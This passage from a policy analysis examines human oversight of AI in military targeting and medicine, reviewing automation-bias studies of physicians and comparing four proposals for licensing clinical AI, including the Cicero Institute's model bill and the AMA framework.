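International rules could in principle provide the missing outside check. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for about a decade, under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. The states involved agree that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because, in the words reprinted in *Law at the Speed of AI*, "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". They have agreed on little else, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums do not even share a definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

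More than 120 states favor a binding treaty, including Austria, Brazil, Costa Rica, Mexico and Pakistan. In September 2025, 42 states gave the expert group a joint statement supporting "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site. Australia did not join them. Britain's defense ministry uses the same phrase in some of its doctrine, while NATO prefers "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is close to the American wording and leaves commanders more discretion.

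That November, 156 states backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee that urged the group to finish its work in preparation for negotiations. The United States and Russia were among the five states that voted against it. China has said that it would accept a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few real systems would qualify. The Geneva group works by consensus, so any of these governments can block a treaty there. The group's mandate called for a draft of possible rules in time for a review conference in November 2026, and the talks have not yet produced a binding agreement.

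A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered the use of Maven at Minab either. The UN deals with targeting software and other military AI in a separate track, which held informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch used them to call for common practices on testing, legal reviews and inquiries after a strike, and for a way for victims to seek redress.

### When the certifier is also the user

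In medicine and law, someone other than the user can start an inquiry. A patient can complain to a board, an opposing lawyer can tell the judge that a cited case does not exist, and the hospital or law firm can't simply decline to publish the result. Utah published early results from its prescription pilot, and most of the state's medical board objected to the program in writing. Nine months after Minab, Congress was still waiting for a report that the Pentagon already had. The military's reviewers may be as skilled as Utah's, but nobody outside the military can check their work.

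Some civilian arrangements are closer to the military one than they appear. A hospital is certifying its own tools when it buys an AI system, decides that its doctors may rely on it and keeps the error reports to itself. The board and the malpractice court still provide a check, but they see only the cases that someone notices and brings.

Even with a separate certifier, advice still escapes review as long as a person formally decides. The FDA is independent of the hospitals that use the software, but the law exempts much of this kind of advice from its review. The Pentagon's directive is ahead of medicine and law on one point, because it requires the armed services to certify that operators understand the particular system they will use, including its limits. A medical board licenses the doctor and the FDA authorizes the device, but usually neither checks whether the doctor has learned when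 to distrust that device.

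## Is it enough that a licensed human signs off?

Professional bodies in medicine and law mostly answer yes. They treat the AI as a tool and hold the licensed person who uses it responsible for the result. That protects a patient or client only if that person catches the tool's mistakes. Researchers have tested this mainly on doctors, who missed many mistakes, including some they would have avoided without the AI.

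### The case for keeping a person responsible

The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, a framework published with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026, is the fullest statement of the profession's position. It accepts that some clinical work will move to technology but leaves five responsibilities with physicians: keeping patients' trust, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in how medicine works, overseeing the use of technology, and preparing future doctors. On judgment, it argues that patients will still rely on physicians for "the synthesis, discernment, and accountability that technology alone cannot" provide.

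There is a good practical case for relying on a licensed human's sign-off, because doctors can already be held to account without new legislation. Physicians also have long experience answering for nurse practitioners and physician assistants who see patients largely on their own. And a doctor may know something that nobody told the software. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, John Whyte of the AMA told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" because health care is delivered to people.

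The framework doesn't specify how long a physician should spend on a review or what she must see before she approves. The AMA describes it as a foundation for later work, not as detailed instructions. But a signature can protect a patient only if the reviewer has time to check the case and the information the decision depends on, enough skill to judge it without the AI, and the freedom to refuse. The framework addresses skill directly, asking the profession to preserve the "independent clinical expertise" that oversight requires.

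### When the advice is wrong

The most direct test of human sign-off is to give doctors bad advice on purpose. In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ChatGPT-4o suggestions that they could consult or ignore. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. About 70% of the participants used the AI, NEJM Clinician reports.

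Experience helps professionals somewhat in catching an AI's mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

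Both experiments compare bad advice with good advice, so they can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI. A third study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), allows that comparison because its 46 physicians, nearly all qualified dermatologists, answered each question alone before they saw the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

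The AI in that study cited its sources, and physicians rated whether each source supported the answer. When the AI was wrong and they saw no support in its citations, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When a citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the questions with convincing wrong answers may have been harder. Still, the result is a problem for the FDA's exemption for advisory software, because these physicians reviewed the basis for the advice and it misled them.

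Other studies have found far less harm. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts estimating the share of tumor cells in a sample abandoned a correct judgment after bad AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and corrected a wrong one after good advice in 29. Time pressure did not make them give in to bad advice more often, but it made their errors larger. In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations, according to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability, so a finding about one kind of review is weak evidence about another.

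None of these error rates resembles ordinary practice. The Pakistani trial planted errors in half of its cases and the mammogram experiment in about a quarter. A doctor who has just approved 500 correct renewals may be less alert than the participants in these studies.

### When the advice is right

The freedom to refuse bad advice also lets doctors refuse good advice, and they often do. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a talk in which Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher, described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists on one standard measure, but seeing its output did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight.

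In a much larger trial in 2025, clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) at 16 Kenyan clinics treated 9,691 patients with or without a language model built into the medical record. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. The adjusted estimate favored the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

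An expert panel also examined 1,000 of the system's most serious alerts and judged about 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice in full in 19.5% of those cases and ignored it in 23.2%, and the panel thought their choices were unjustified in 71.6%. As far as anyone could tell, the system did not harm patients, and the clinicians' notes and treatment plans improved. But a tool that clinicians may disregard can improve care only to the extent that they act on its advice.

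### Doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone

These comparisons began with GPT-4. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of the physicians use GPT-4. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

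One explanation was that doctors didn't know how to use the AI. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of GPT-4 built to compare its diagnosis with the doctor's and comment on the differences. Physicians scored 75% with ordinary references, 82% when they answered first and then consulted the AI, and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone scored 87% in the detailed results and 90% in the abstract, and neither figure differed significantly from the scores of doctors who used it. Better design closed most of the gap between doctors using the AI and the AI alone, at least with this model.

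The newest model in these comparisons is GPT-5.4. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated), 101 American generalist physicians wrote management plans in April 2026 for cases that would normally go to a specialist. Those with access to AI did better than those without it, but worse than the leading models working alone. When they used the model, they exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it, and they left out many of its good suggestions. If they had adopted all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and GPT-5.4's, so the doctors were contributing something the model had missed.

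The scoring may favor the AI. Another model graded the plans against a specialists' checklist and counted anything unstated as an omission, and busy doctors leave a lot unstated. The cases also came in writing, with examination and test results included. Whyte's usual example is a patient with chest pain in an emergency room, where someone still has to do the examination and tests.

Even so, a reviewer who scores below the system she reviews is in a weak position to correct it. "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?", a JAMA essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and others, argues that keeping a doctor in the loop may eventually make care worse (title as given in Medical Economics, *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace*, 2026). Emanuel and his co-authors expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical workflows by 2030, according to Axios.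 The trials support their argument for written cases but not yet for patients, because none of them let an AI treat patients alone and then counted the results.

### Whether the skill lasts

A reviewer's independent skill could also fade if she rarely uses it. The evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor works. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021 and continued to do some examinations without it. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth or cancer fell from 28.4% in the three months before the system arrived to 22.4% in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 procedures each.

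The study, published in 2025, made people worry about deskilling, but it was observational. The patients before and after differed somewhat, and Zhou notes that it did not report how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, noted in comments carried by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. Tired or hurried doctors would find less even if their skills had not declined.

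A Norwegian trial planned in advance to test the same question found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their original rate.

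The Norwegian result deserves somewhat more weight because of its design, though 13 doctors is a small group. Neither study covers the harder case of a trainee who has used a language model since medical school, never acquired the skill herself, and will one day be the reviewer.

### What review catches

How much a sign-off protects patients depends on how the review is done. Suppose software decides 10,000 prescription renewals and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 100 errors. A physician who reads every decision before it takes effect and catches half of the errors lets 50 through. If she instead checks a random 10% afterward, her sample contains about ten errors and she finds about five, but all 100 have already reached patients.

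Sampling can also uncover patterns, such as five similar errors, that may reveal a fault the developer can fix for every patient. Utah's phased plan would gradually replace prevention with this kind of monitoring.

The number of errors that reach patients equals the number of cases times the AI's error rate times the share of errors the reviewer misses. The table assumes that reviewers grow less watchful as the software improves, and that they are no more careful when they review only a sample of cases.

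| AI error rate | Errors in 10,000 cases | Share the reviewer catches | Errors caught in advance | Errors reaching patients | Errors found by a 10% sample afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.8% | 80 | 25% | 20 | 60 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10% | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |

In the second row, the software makes fewer errors than in the first, but more patients get a wrong decision because the reviewer's attention fell faster than the error rate. Patients are much safer in the third row, almost entirely because of the software. At two minutes a case, reviewing all 10,000 takes about 333 hours, enough time for 1,000 twenty-minute appointments. The reviewer spends under seven hours for each error caught in the first row, and all 333 hours to catch a single error in the third.

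Reviewers also make mistakes. In the first row the software gets 9,900 cases right, and if the physician wrongly changes one in 200 of those, she creates about 50 new errors, as many as she caught. In the third row she would break even only if she wrongly changed about one correct decision in 10,000, and few people are that reliable. A rule that lets reviewers stop a decision but not rewrite it would limit the harm, since a mistaken refusal usually means a delay or an extra appointment for the patient.

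Nobody knows the real catch rates for most of these tasks. The fall in watchfulness is also an assumption, though a plausible one. Wu and colleagues warn that more accurate systems can make the remaining errors harder to detect.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although that person had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on the system and its maker. One of her cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and pilots who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude stalled the plane. Public blame fell more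 on the pilots than on a design that had left them out of practice and then suddenly required them to take over.

Wu and colleagues observe that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it, although the models cannot reliably signal when they are unsure. This suits developers because a licensed reviewer helps keep advisory software outside the FDA's device rules and is the obvious person to blame when the advice is wrong. If she overrides the software and is wrong, she may also have to explain that decision in court.

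Elish's idea does not excuse everyone who signs. The lawyers whom courts have fined for invented citations could have looked up the cases in a few minutes, so the blame was fair. A physician with 300 renewals in her queue and no blood tests on her screen can't find the high potassium result, however careful she is. The same four conditions (time, information, skill and the power to refuse) distinguish the two cases.

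Utah has promised not to discipline physicians who merely lend their names to prescription renewals, which at least keeps them from taking the blame for the AI's mistakes. Doctors' groups want developers to be responsible for the AI's performance and physicians to keep the final say. Both requests are reasonable, but together they weaken the argument that the doctor's signature is what makes the patient safe.

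### Designing a review that works

Defenders of sign-off can reply that most of these experiments tested badly designed review, in which doctors got an answer and nothing to help them doubt it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to fix that in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each suggestion, a traffic light and a numerical rating from three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, though the true gain could be from about 1 to 14 points. Because the extra models did much of the checking, this supports human review with an independent AI check more than human review alone.

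Another common proposal is to make the reviewer decide before she sees the AI's answer. Earlier research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that this reduces over-reliance, but it may also make reviewers less accurate when the AI is good. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who decided first. The AI's answers contained no planted errors, so the trial did not measure how much deciding first helps when the AI is wrong.

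Google has tested a system built around sign-off. Its AI interviews the patient but may not give individual medical advice. It then drafts a note and a message to the patient, and a physician can read the full transcript, edit anything, approve the message or ask to see the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career doctors working under the same restriction in 60 simulated consultations. The AI's notes and proposed plans were better, as were the decisions after a physician's review. Reviewing also took less time than full consultations had in earlier studies. The patients were actors and most of the researchers worked for Google, but the design gives the physician information and a power to refuse that many other systems don't.

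The best evidence from real patients comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, AI scored each scan for risk to decide whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University. ecancer reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44% and that 12% fewer women were diagnosed with breast cancer in the period after screening. The trial was designed to show only that screening with AI was no worse than double reading, and it did (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

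A radiologist still looked at every scan in that trial, and the clinic used the AI to decide which scans needed a second reader. Mammography also suits review because the evidence is in the image and a trained person can check a marked spot quickly. The general rule in *Trusting the Tool* is that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task, and can increase it otherwise. A legal citation is easy to check, and a lisinopril renewal would be too if the blood test results were on the screen.

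Open-ended advice is hard for a reviewer to check. Wu and colleagues found that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in AI recommendations, and a reviewer reading a sensible plan may have no reason to suspect that a test is missing. To catch the omission, she would have to work through the case herself, which would use up the time the AI was supposed to save. Officers approving a long list of targets within minutes face the same difficulty, and they have less chance of finding out afterward that they were wrong.

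A hospital could find out which kind of task it has by slipping known errors into its reviewers' queue, as the researchers did, and counting the ones that get through. It would stop those errors before they reached a patient. The measured catch rates could then replace the invented ones in the table.

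## What would a license for an AI system contain?

A license would shift most of the checking from individual cases to the system as a whole. Physicians who review an AI's answers one at a time miss many of its errors. A licensing body would instead test the system in advance, observe it treating patients for a time, and then let it do a defined set of tasks with less supervision or none.

Four American proposals describe such a license, all of them for medicine. Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra published theirs in JAMA Internal Medicine in November 2025, and Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published theirs in JAMA in April 2026. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures. On October 13, 2026, the AMA released a framework that uses "licensure" for something much narrower. The proposals differ most in what the license attaches to.

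| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Cicero Institute | AMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What gets the license | An AI model | An AI model in a particular setting | A company that treats patients through AI | One clinical function of an AI system |
| Who grants it | Ideally a federal digital licensing board | A federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight | The state's licensing division | Probably the FDA, judging by the AMA's other policies |
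| Entry test | Examinations for each listed competency | A median score or better on doctors' examinations | State benchmarks, insurance and a bond | Evidence for that function |
| Supervised period | A pilot in accredited health systems | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing cases | Two years, unless the state agrees to end it sooner | Physician oversight throughout |
| Scope | Listed functions, patients and degree of independence | Listed tasks in that setting | A license class and a level from L0 to L3 | The function and nothing else |
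| Renewal | New tests every year | Every one or two years | Yearly performance reports | Depends on continued performance |

### A license modeled on the nurse practitioner's

Bressman and colleagues start from how states license nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who do some work on their own and some under a doctor. A table comparing the two, from their article and reprinted by Penn LDI, gives AI a counterpart for most stages of a clinician's career. The model would have to pass technical tests in a fixed list of competencies, the equivalent of a board examination. It would also go through a supervised pilot, the equivalent of residency, the years of hospital training after medical school. The pilot would take place in nationally accredited "implementation centers", health systems that already have experience with AI.

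The license would be much narrower than a doctor's. For each function, such as interpreting images, it would specify which patients the model may serve and how closely a clinician must supervise it. A hospital's AI committee would then choose which of those functions to use on the hospital's wards, much as a hospital decides which procedures a surgeon may perform. The committee could switch the model off if its results at that hospital fell below a threshold. Each year the developer would run updated tests and report how the model had performed with patients.

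The proposal's preferred option is a new federal board to run the licensing system, but it also describes a version that uses existing bodies. The FDA would assess models before release, so developers would not have to apply to 50 state authorities. State medical boards would then take over, with a federal body keeping their standards aligned.

The analogy leaves out medical school. A doctor must graduate from an accredited school and pass an exam, whereas the AI has to pass tests and a pilot, and nobody inspects how the company trained it. American medicine worked much the same way before Flexner's survey, with poor results. Good enough tests might make inspecting the training unnecessary, but whether such tests exist is disputed. Utah's "digital residency" option would fill this gap by having the FDA evaluate the AI's training first.

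### A federal license with a pass mark

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel have in mind more ambitious AI agents that decide on care "independently, without per-case clinician review" (quoted in Hodges, 2026, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*). Their reason is the shortage of doctors. Bergman told Penn LDI that using AI to make existing clinicians faster has limited benefit, because there are only so many of them and seeing more patients could burn them out. He thinks only a system that handles a defined part of care with little or no supervision adds real capacity.

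The entry test is the most specific of the four. The model would have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three parts of the United States Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty boards. Leading models could probably do this easily, though it would be a harsh standard for people, since doctors only have to pass and about half of them score below the median. The examiners have reported the first part only as pass or fail since 2022, so they would have to start releasing a median again.

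The licensing decision would therefore depend mostly on the supervised period. The model would treat a set number of patients in the clinic where it would be used, while human clinicians reviewed its cases. Bergman ties the license to the setting because, he writes, "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool sold by a large medical-records company. When outside researchers tested it in 2021 at one academic health system, it missed about two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

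How well this would work depends on how broadly the new office defined a setting. If each clinic counted as its own setting, the supervised period would require clinicians in places that don't have them. If "rural primary care" counted as one setting, a few clinics could produce the evidence for hundreds of others, but the license would rest partly on the assumption that the clinics are alike.

Developers' fees would fund the office, as such fees partly fund the FDA. The office would draw on the specialty boards and the bodies that accredit residency programs and hospitals to set its benchmarks. Developers could consult the office before applying.

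### A state license for the company

The Cicero Institute's bill would license a business. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, founded the institute, according to the physician Azra Bihorac's Nonalgorithmic post *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). The institute published version 2.0 of the bill in August 2026 and version 2.1 on September 25. Earlier versions introduced in Idaho and Iowa in 2026 did not pass.

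The bill creates a new type of health care provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider", which is a company that the state licenses to deliver care through AI. Each license carries a level:

- L0 is voluntary, for tools that need no license but whose makers want one, for instance to bill insurers separately.
- L1 covers advice on critical or urgent conditions.
- L2 lets the AI act while a licensed human supervises and can step in.
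- L3 lets it diagnose, treat or prescribe without a person supervising each case.

The license would also specify a class. Class B is for products that the FDA has already cleared, and Class C is for therapy, coaching and monitoring that don't involve making a diagnosis. Class A covers services that the state treats as medical practice and that don't rely on FDA clearance. The Healthy Technology Act would require permission from both a state and the FDA, whereas Class A would try to rely on the state's permission alone, although the bill also disclaims any conflict with federal law.

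To get a license, a company has to meet benchmarks that the state publishes, which must reflect the performance of a reasonably prudent human provider in the same specialty. According to the August text, it also needs malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000, a physician as medical director, background checks on its large shareholders, and a plan for moving patients' records if it goes out of business. New companies get a provisional license for two years. During that time the state can restrict them to certain counties, conditions or numbers of patients, and can require physicians to review their first cases, much as Utah did with Doctronic. A company that clearly beats the benchmarks can ask for a full license early.

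The state has 30 days to say whether an application is complete and then 90 days to rule on it, with 30 more if the project needs a full ethics review. If it misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional license once a company official swears, under penalty of perjury, that the company has met the requirements. That license lasts 90 days or until the state rules, whichever comes first. A system could therefore be treating patients before an overworked agency has finished examining it.

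Rules that narrow what AI providers may do are harder to adopt than rules that widen it. A restriction needs a two-thirds vote, or six votes, from a nine-member advisory board whose members the governor appoints and can remove at any time. Four members must be licensed health professionals and one must be a member of the public. The other four come from fields such as health technology, ethics, engineering and hospital administration. If all four health professionals and the public member want a restriction, they still need one more vote. The state must also show that the restriction addresses a proven safety risk in the least restrictive way.

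The definition of advisory AI has loosened over time. Iowa's bill HSB 766 defined it as a tool whose user should review each suggestion, put it in context and decide whether to act on it "for each patient encounter". In the institute's August text, the user only has to "determine how to proceed". This matters because advice on chronic and non-urgent conditions needs no license.

The bill is likely to come back. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a mostly conservative association of state legislators, posted a draft of it, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, for its members to debate and vote on. Bihorac expects AI licensing to reach more legislatures in 2027.

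### Permission for one function

The AMA's framework sets a principle that any of the other authors could accept: "Clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." The AMA differs from them in how it defines licensure. According to Nonalgorithmic, a footnote in the framework explains that the term means permission to work in "a defined clinical capacity", not a license to practice medicine. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) describes four questions in the framework about which tasks an AI agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does.

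A doctor's license covers the whole of medicine and leaves her to judge which parts she is competent to practice. The AMA's permission would cover a single function, such as adjusting an insulin dose within set limits, and the developer would have to produce evidence for that function. This is closer to the FDA's idea of intended use than to a license, but the developer would also have to keep proving that the system works.

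The framework's title refers to AI "assuming clinical functions", but in June the AMA's delegates had voted that AI should assist doctors and not decide autonomously. The two positions are consistent if a physician still oversees the AI agent that performs the function. In November the AMA announced a "clear line" between AI as a supporting tool and the practice of medicine, which suggests that it intends physicians to keep that oversight.

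The narrowness makes the permission easy to test. It also means that someone else has to deal with whatever the patient brings up next.

### One clinic under all four

Suppose a primary-care clinic in a remote county has lost its last doctor, and a nurse practitioner drives in two days a week. The clinic wants an AI system that can interview patients, order blood tests, renew prescriptions and refer people to a hospital. On a day when the nurse practitioner is away, the woman who takes lisinopril comes in with an empty bottle.

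Under the plan by Bressman and colleagues, the system would arrive with a record from accredited centers. Those would probably be large hospitals, whose patients are more likely to have recent blood tests on file. If the license let the system take histories on its own but required a clinician to approve renewals, the woman would have to wait for the nurse practitioner's next visit. If the license treated an unchanged renewal as low risk, the system could check her potassium and renew the drug itself. The clinic would also have to vet the system locally, but few remote clinics have an AI committee. One solution might be a rule like Medicare's for remote doctors, which lets one hospital rely on another's vetting.

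Bergman's own example is a clinic much like this one. The AI's supervised period would take place there, with clinicians presumably reviewing its work remotely. After that, the AI could take the woman's full history, notice that nobody had tested her potassium lately, recommend a test, and hand over anything that looked serious. It might not be allowed to prescribe without a clinician, in which case she would still go home without pills unless a clinician was available online. Bergman argues for licensing AI on the grounds that only autonomous systems can relieve the shortage, but a license with that limit would leave this clinic dependent on a clinician for every prescription. That may be the right place to start, though the benefit would come later, as the scope widened.

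The Cicero bill would let the system do the most. Because high blood pressure is a chronic condition and the system would act alone, the company would need an L3 license. The system could then order the blood test and renew the lisinopril, since the bill bars only controlled substances. The woman would first have to acknowledge that her provider was an AI system without "routine human clinical oversight".

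If the state had capped the number of patients during the provisional period, the cap might not apply to her. The bill lifts such caps for a patient who consents and lives in a federally designated shortage area, provided a physician refers her or vouches for her eligibility. Most patients of a clinic like this would live in such an area. The bill therefore lifts caps on place and number in the areas most likely to need those limits, although the state could still require a physician to review the first cases.

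The AMA's permission might cover checking a renewal request against a guideline. A physician would still direct the woman's care. Under the AMA's older policy, the "qualified human" at each checkpoint must also be a physician, so the clinic would need a doctor by video instead of the nurse practitioner. If the woman mentioned that she was sleeping badly, the system would not be permitted to advise her about it.

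Only the Cicero bill would clearly allow the system to renew her prescription that day. It is also the only design that could have allowed the system into the clinic on the company's sworn statement alone.

### Who is the license holder answerable for?

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye responded to the article by Bressman and colleagues in an accompanying JAMA Internal Medicine editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They called the proposal a "clever thought experiment" and liked its flexibility. They agreed that generative models make mistakes much as people do, through gaps in knowledge and lapses in judgment. But they thought some central regulation would still be needed, because someone must assess the harm a model could do before anyone uses it. They also considered it unresolved who would take responsibility for the AI's decisions and errors.

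A nurse practitioner's license settles who is responsible for her decisions, because it names the person who makes them. A license for a model names something that can't answer a complaint. Bressman and colleagues would assign responsibility according to how independently the AI works. A supervising clinician and her institution would answer for high-risk or restricted functions, and the developer for those the AI performs largely alone. The AMA, in a brief released on October 29, divides responsibility according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent the harm. Courts would still have to decide how to apply either rule when awarding damages.

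Both answers are harder to apply when several companies contribute to one system, because "the developer" could mean any of them. The Cicero bill handles this better by making the company that offers the service the licensee, whoever built the parts. Patients would know whom to complain about, and the licensee would have a reason to choose its suppliers carefully.

Bihorac objects that a company's license is a poor substitute for a doctor's. A board can examine a doctor, discipline her and ask her to explain a choice. Under the bill, software makes the choice and the state can fine the company, but the medical director, the only physician in the structure, is not liable for the AI's outputs just for holding that position. England's regulator also licensed a company, Garfield.Law, but it made named solicitors answer for the system's work.

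A company license also has a weakness, because a good test result applies to a particular version of a system in a particular setting. A company could pass with one model and then replace it with another. A better license would probably combine the designs. The company would hold it, but it would cover only a named version, used in a setting like the one where it was tested.

### Who could examine the system?

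Rittenberg and colleagues' second doubt was about expertise. They wrote that medical boards are well placed to license clinicians, but that it "remains to be seen" whether anyone could build a comparable system with the necessary knowledge of AI.

Each proposal relies on different experts. Bressman and colleagues could rely on the FDA, which has reviewed software for decades but has yet to authorize a generative model to make clinical judgments. Bergman would turn to the bodies that accredit hospitals and residencies, which know a lot about training people but little about testing software. The Cicero bill reserves four of the nine board seats for people with expertise in any of several fields, so a governor could fill all four without appointing anyone who has ever evaluated an AI system. The state could also accept certification by an independent third party, but no good one exists.

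Utah's experience is mildly encouraging, since a small office with no history of regulating medicine tightened Doctronic's rules as problems came up. But it took members of the medical and pharmacy boards to get flecainide off the list. A licensing body would need both drug experts and AI experts before the system went live.

Expert review also takes time. The bill sets the same 90-day limit for every system, which may be reasonable for a tool that checks vaccination dates but is short for one that would diagnose and treat critically ill patients alone. The supervised period is supposed to make up for a quick initial decision, but it can do so only if the state uses its optional power to restrict the company during those two years.

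### Physicians and nurses

Physicians organized against the Cicero bill early. A draft resolution against independent licenses for AI "providers", which the AMA (2026) received in March, lists the bill among its references. By autumn the AMA was more flexible and could accept AI in a clinical function if the evidence was good. It still rejected the bill's central idea, that an AI service can itself be the patient's provider.

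The institute answers that doctors are protecting their incomes, and the bill contains a legislative finding that regulation should not serve "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions". The suspicion is partly fair, since the AMA's definition of a qualified human excludes nurse practitioners. But the finding doesn't address the physicians' argument that medical work consists partly of noticing what nobody asked about, which a benchmark for diagnosing listed conditions doesn't measure.

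Nurses have as much at stake as doctors, though the debate has been mostly about doctors. The bill covers "other licensed clinical practice" as well as medicine, and the August text lists triaging patients, monitoring them and predicting whether they will deteriorate among the functions an AI service could perform. This work takes up a large part of a hospital nurse's day. National Nurses United, the country's largest union of registered nurses, has campaigned against AI that displaces nurses' judgment, and in April 2024 nurses protested outside a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco. The union objects that employers will use the technology to cut staff, leaving patients without the nurse who would have noticed that they looked gray.

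A clause in the bill strengthens this objection by barring other licensing boards from adopting rules that restrict or put conditions on relying on a licensed AI service. A nursing board therefore probably could not require nurses to check an AI's drug order against the patient's record before giving the drug. Boards could still regulate a nurse's independent conduct, but the line between reliance and independent conduct isn't clear. The experiments on automation bias suggest that people need more encouragement to question a machine, but this clause would stop their own boards from providing it.

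Supporters of the bill can reply that the clinic in the remote county has no nurse to displace on three days out of five, so the alternative to the AI on those days is no visit at all. That is a good argument for using the AI at the clinic, but a full license permits practice throughout the state, so a company could offer the same service in a city hospital with a full nursing staff. A license limited to places with a documented shortage would meet much of the nurses' objection, but the bill lets the state impose that limit only during the provisional period.

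### Does the bill favor the companies?

Bihorac notes that the bill warns against protecting the professions, yet its cap on damages, two-thirds rule and insurance provisions "plainly serve the economic interests of AI companies". The Cicero Institute's early publicity supports her. Its January memo, *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026), offers "legal certainty for investors" and chances for startups to deploy highly autonomous systems "without waiting for multi-year federal device clearances".

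The more important advantage is in the burden of proof. A medical graduate must show that she is competent before a state admits her, and a device maker must show the FDA that its device is safe. Applicants under the Cicero bill also submit evidence, but the bill presumes that AI services within its scope are authorized unless the state identifies a specific risk backed by data. When a technology is new, the state is especially unlikely to have data on rare harms, since the companies hold most of it.

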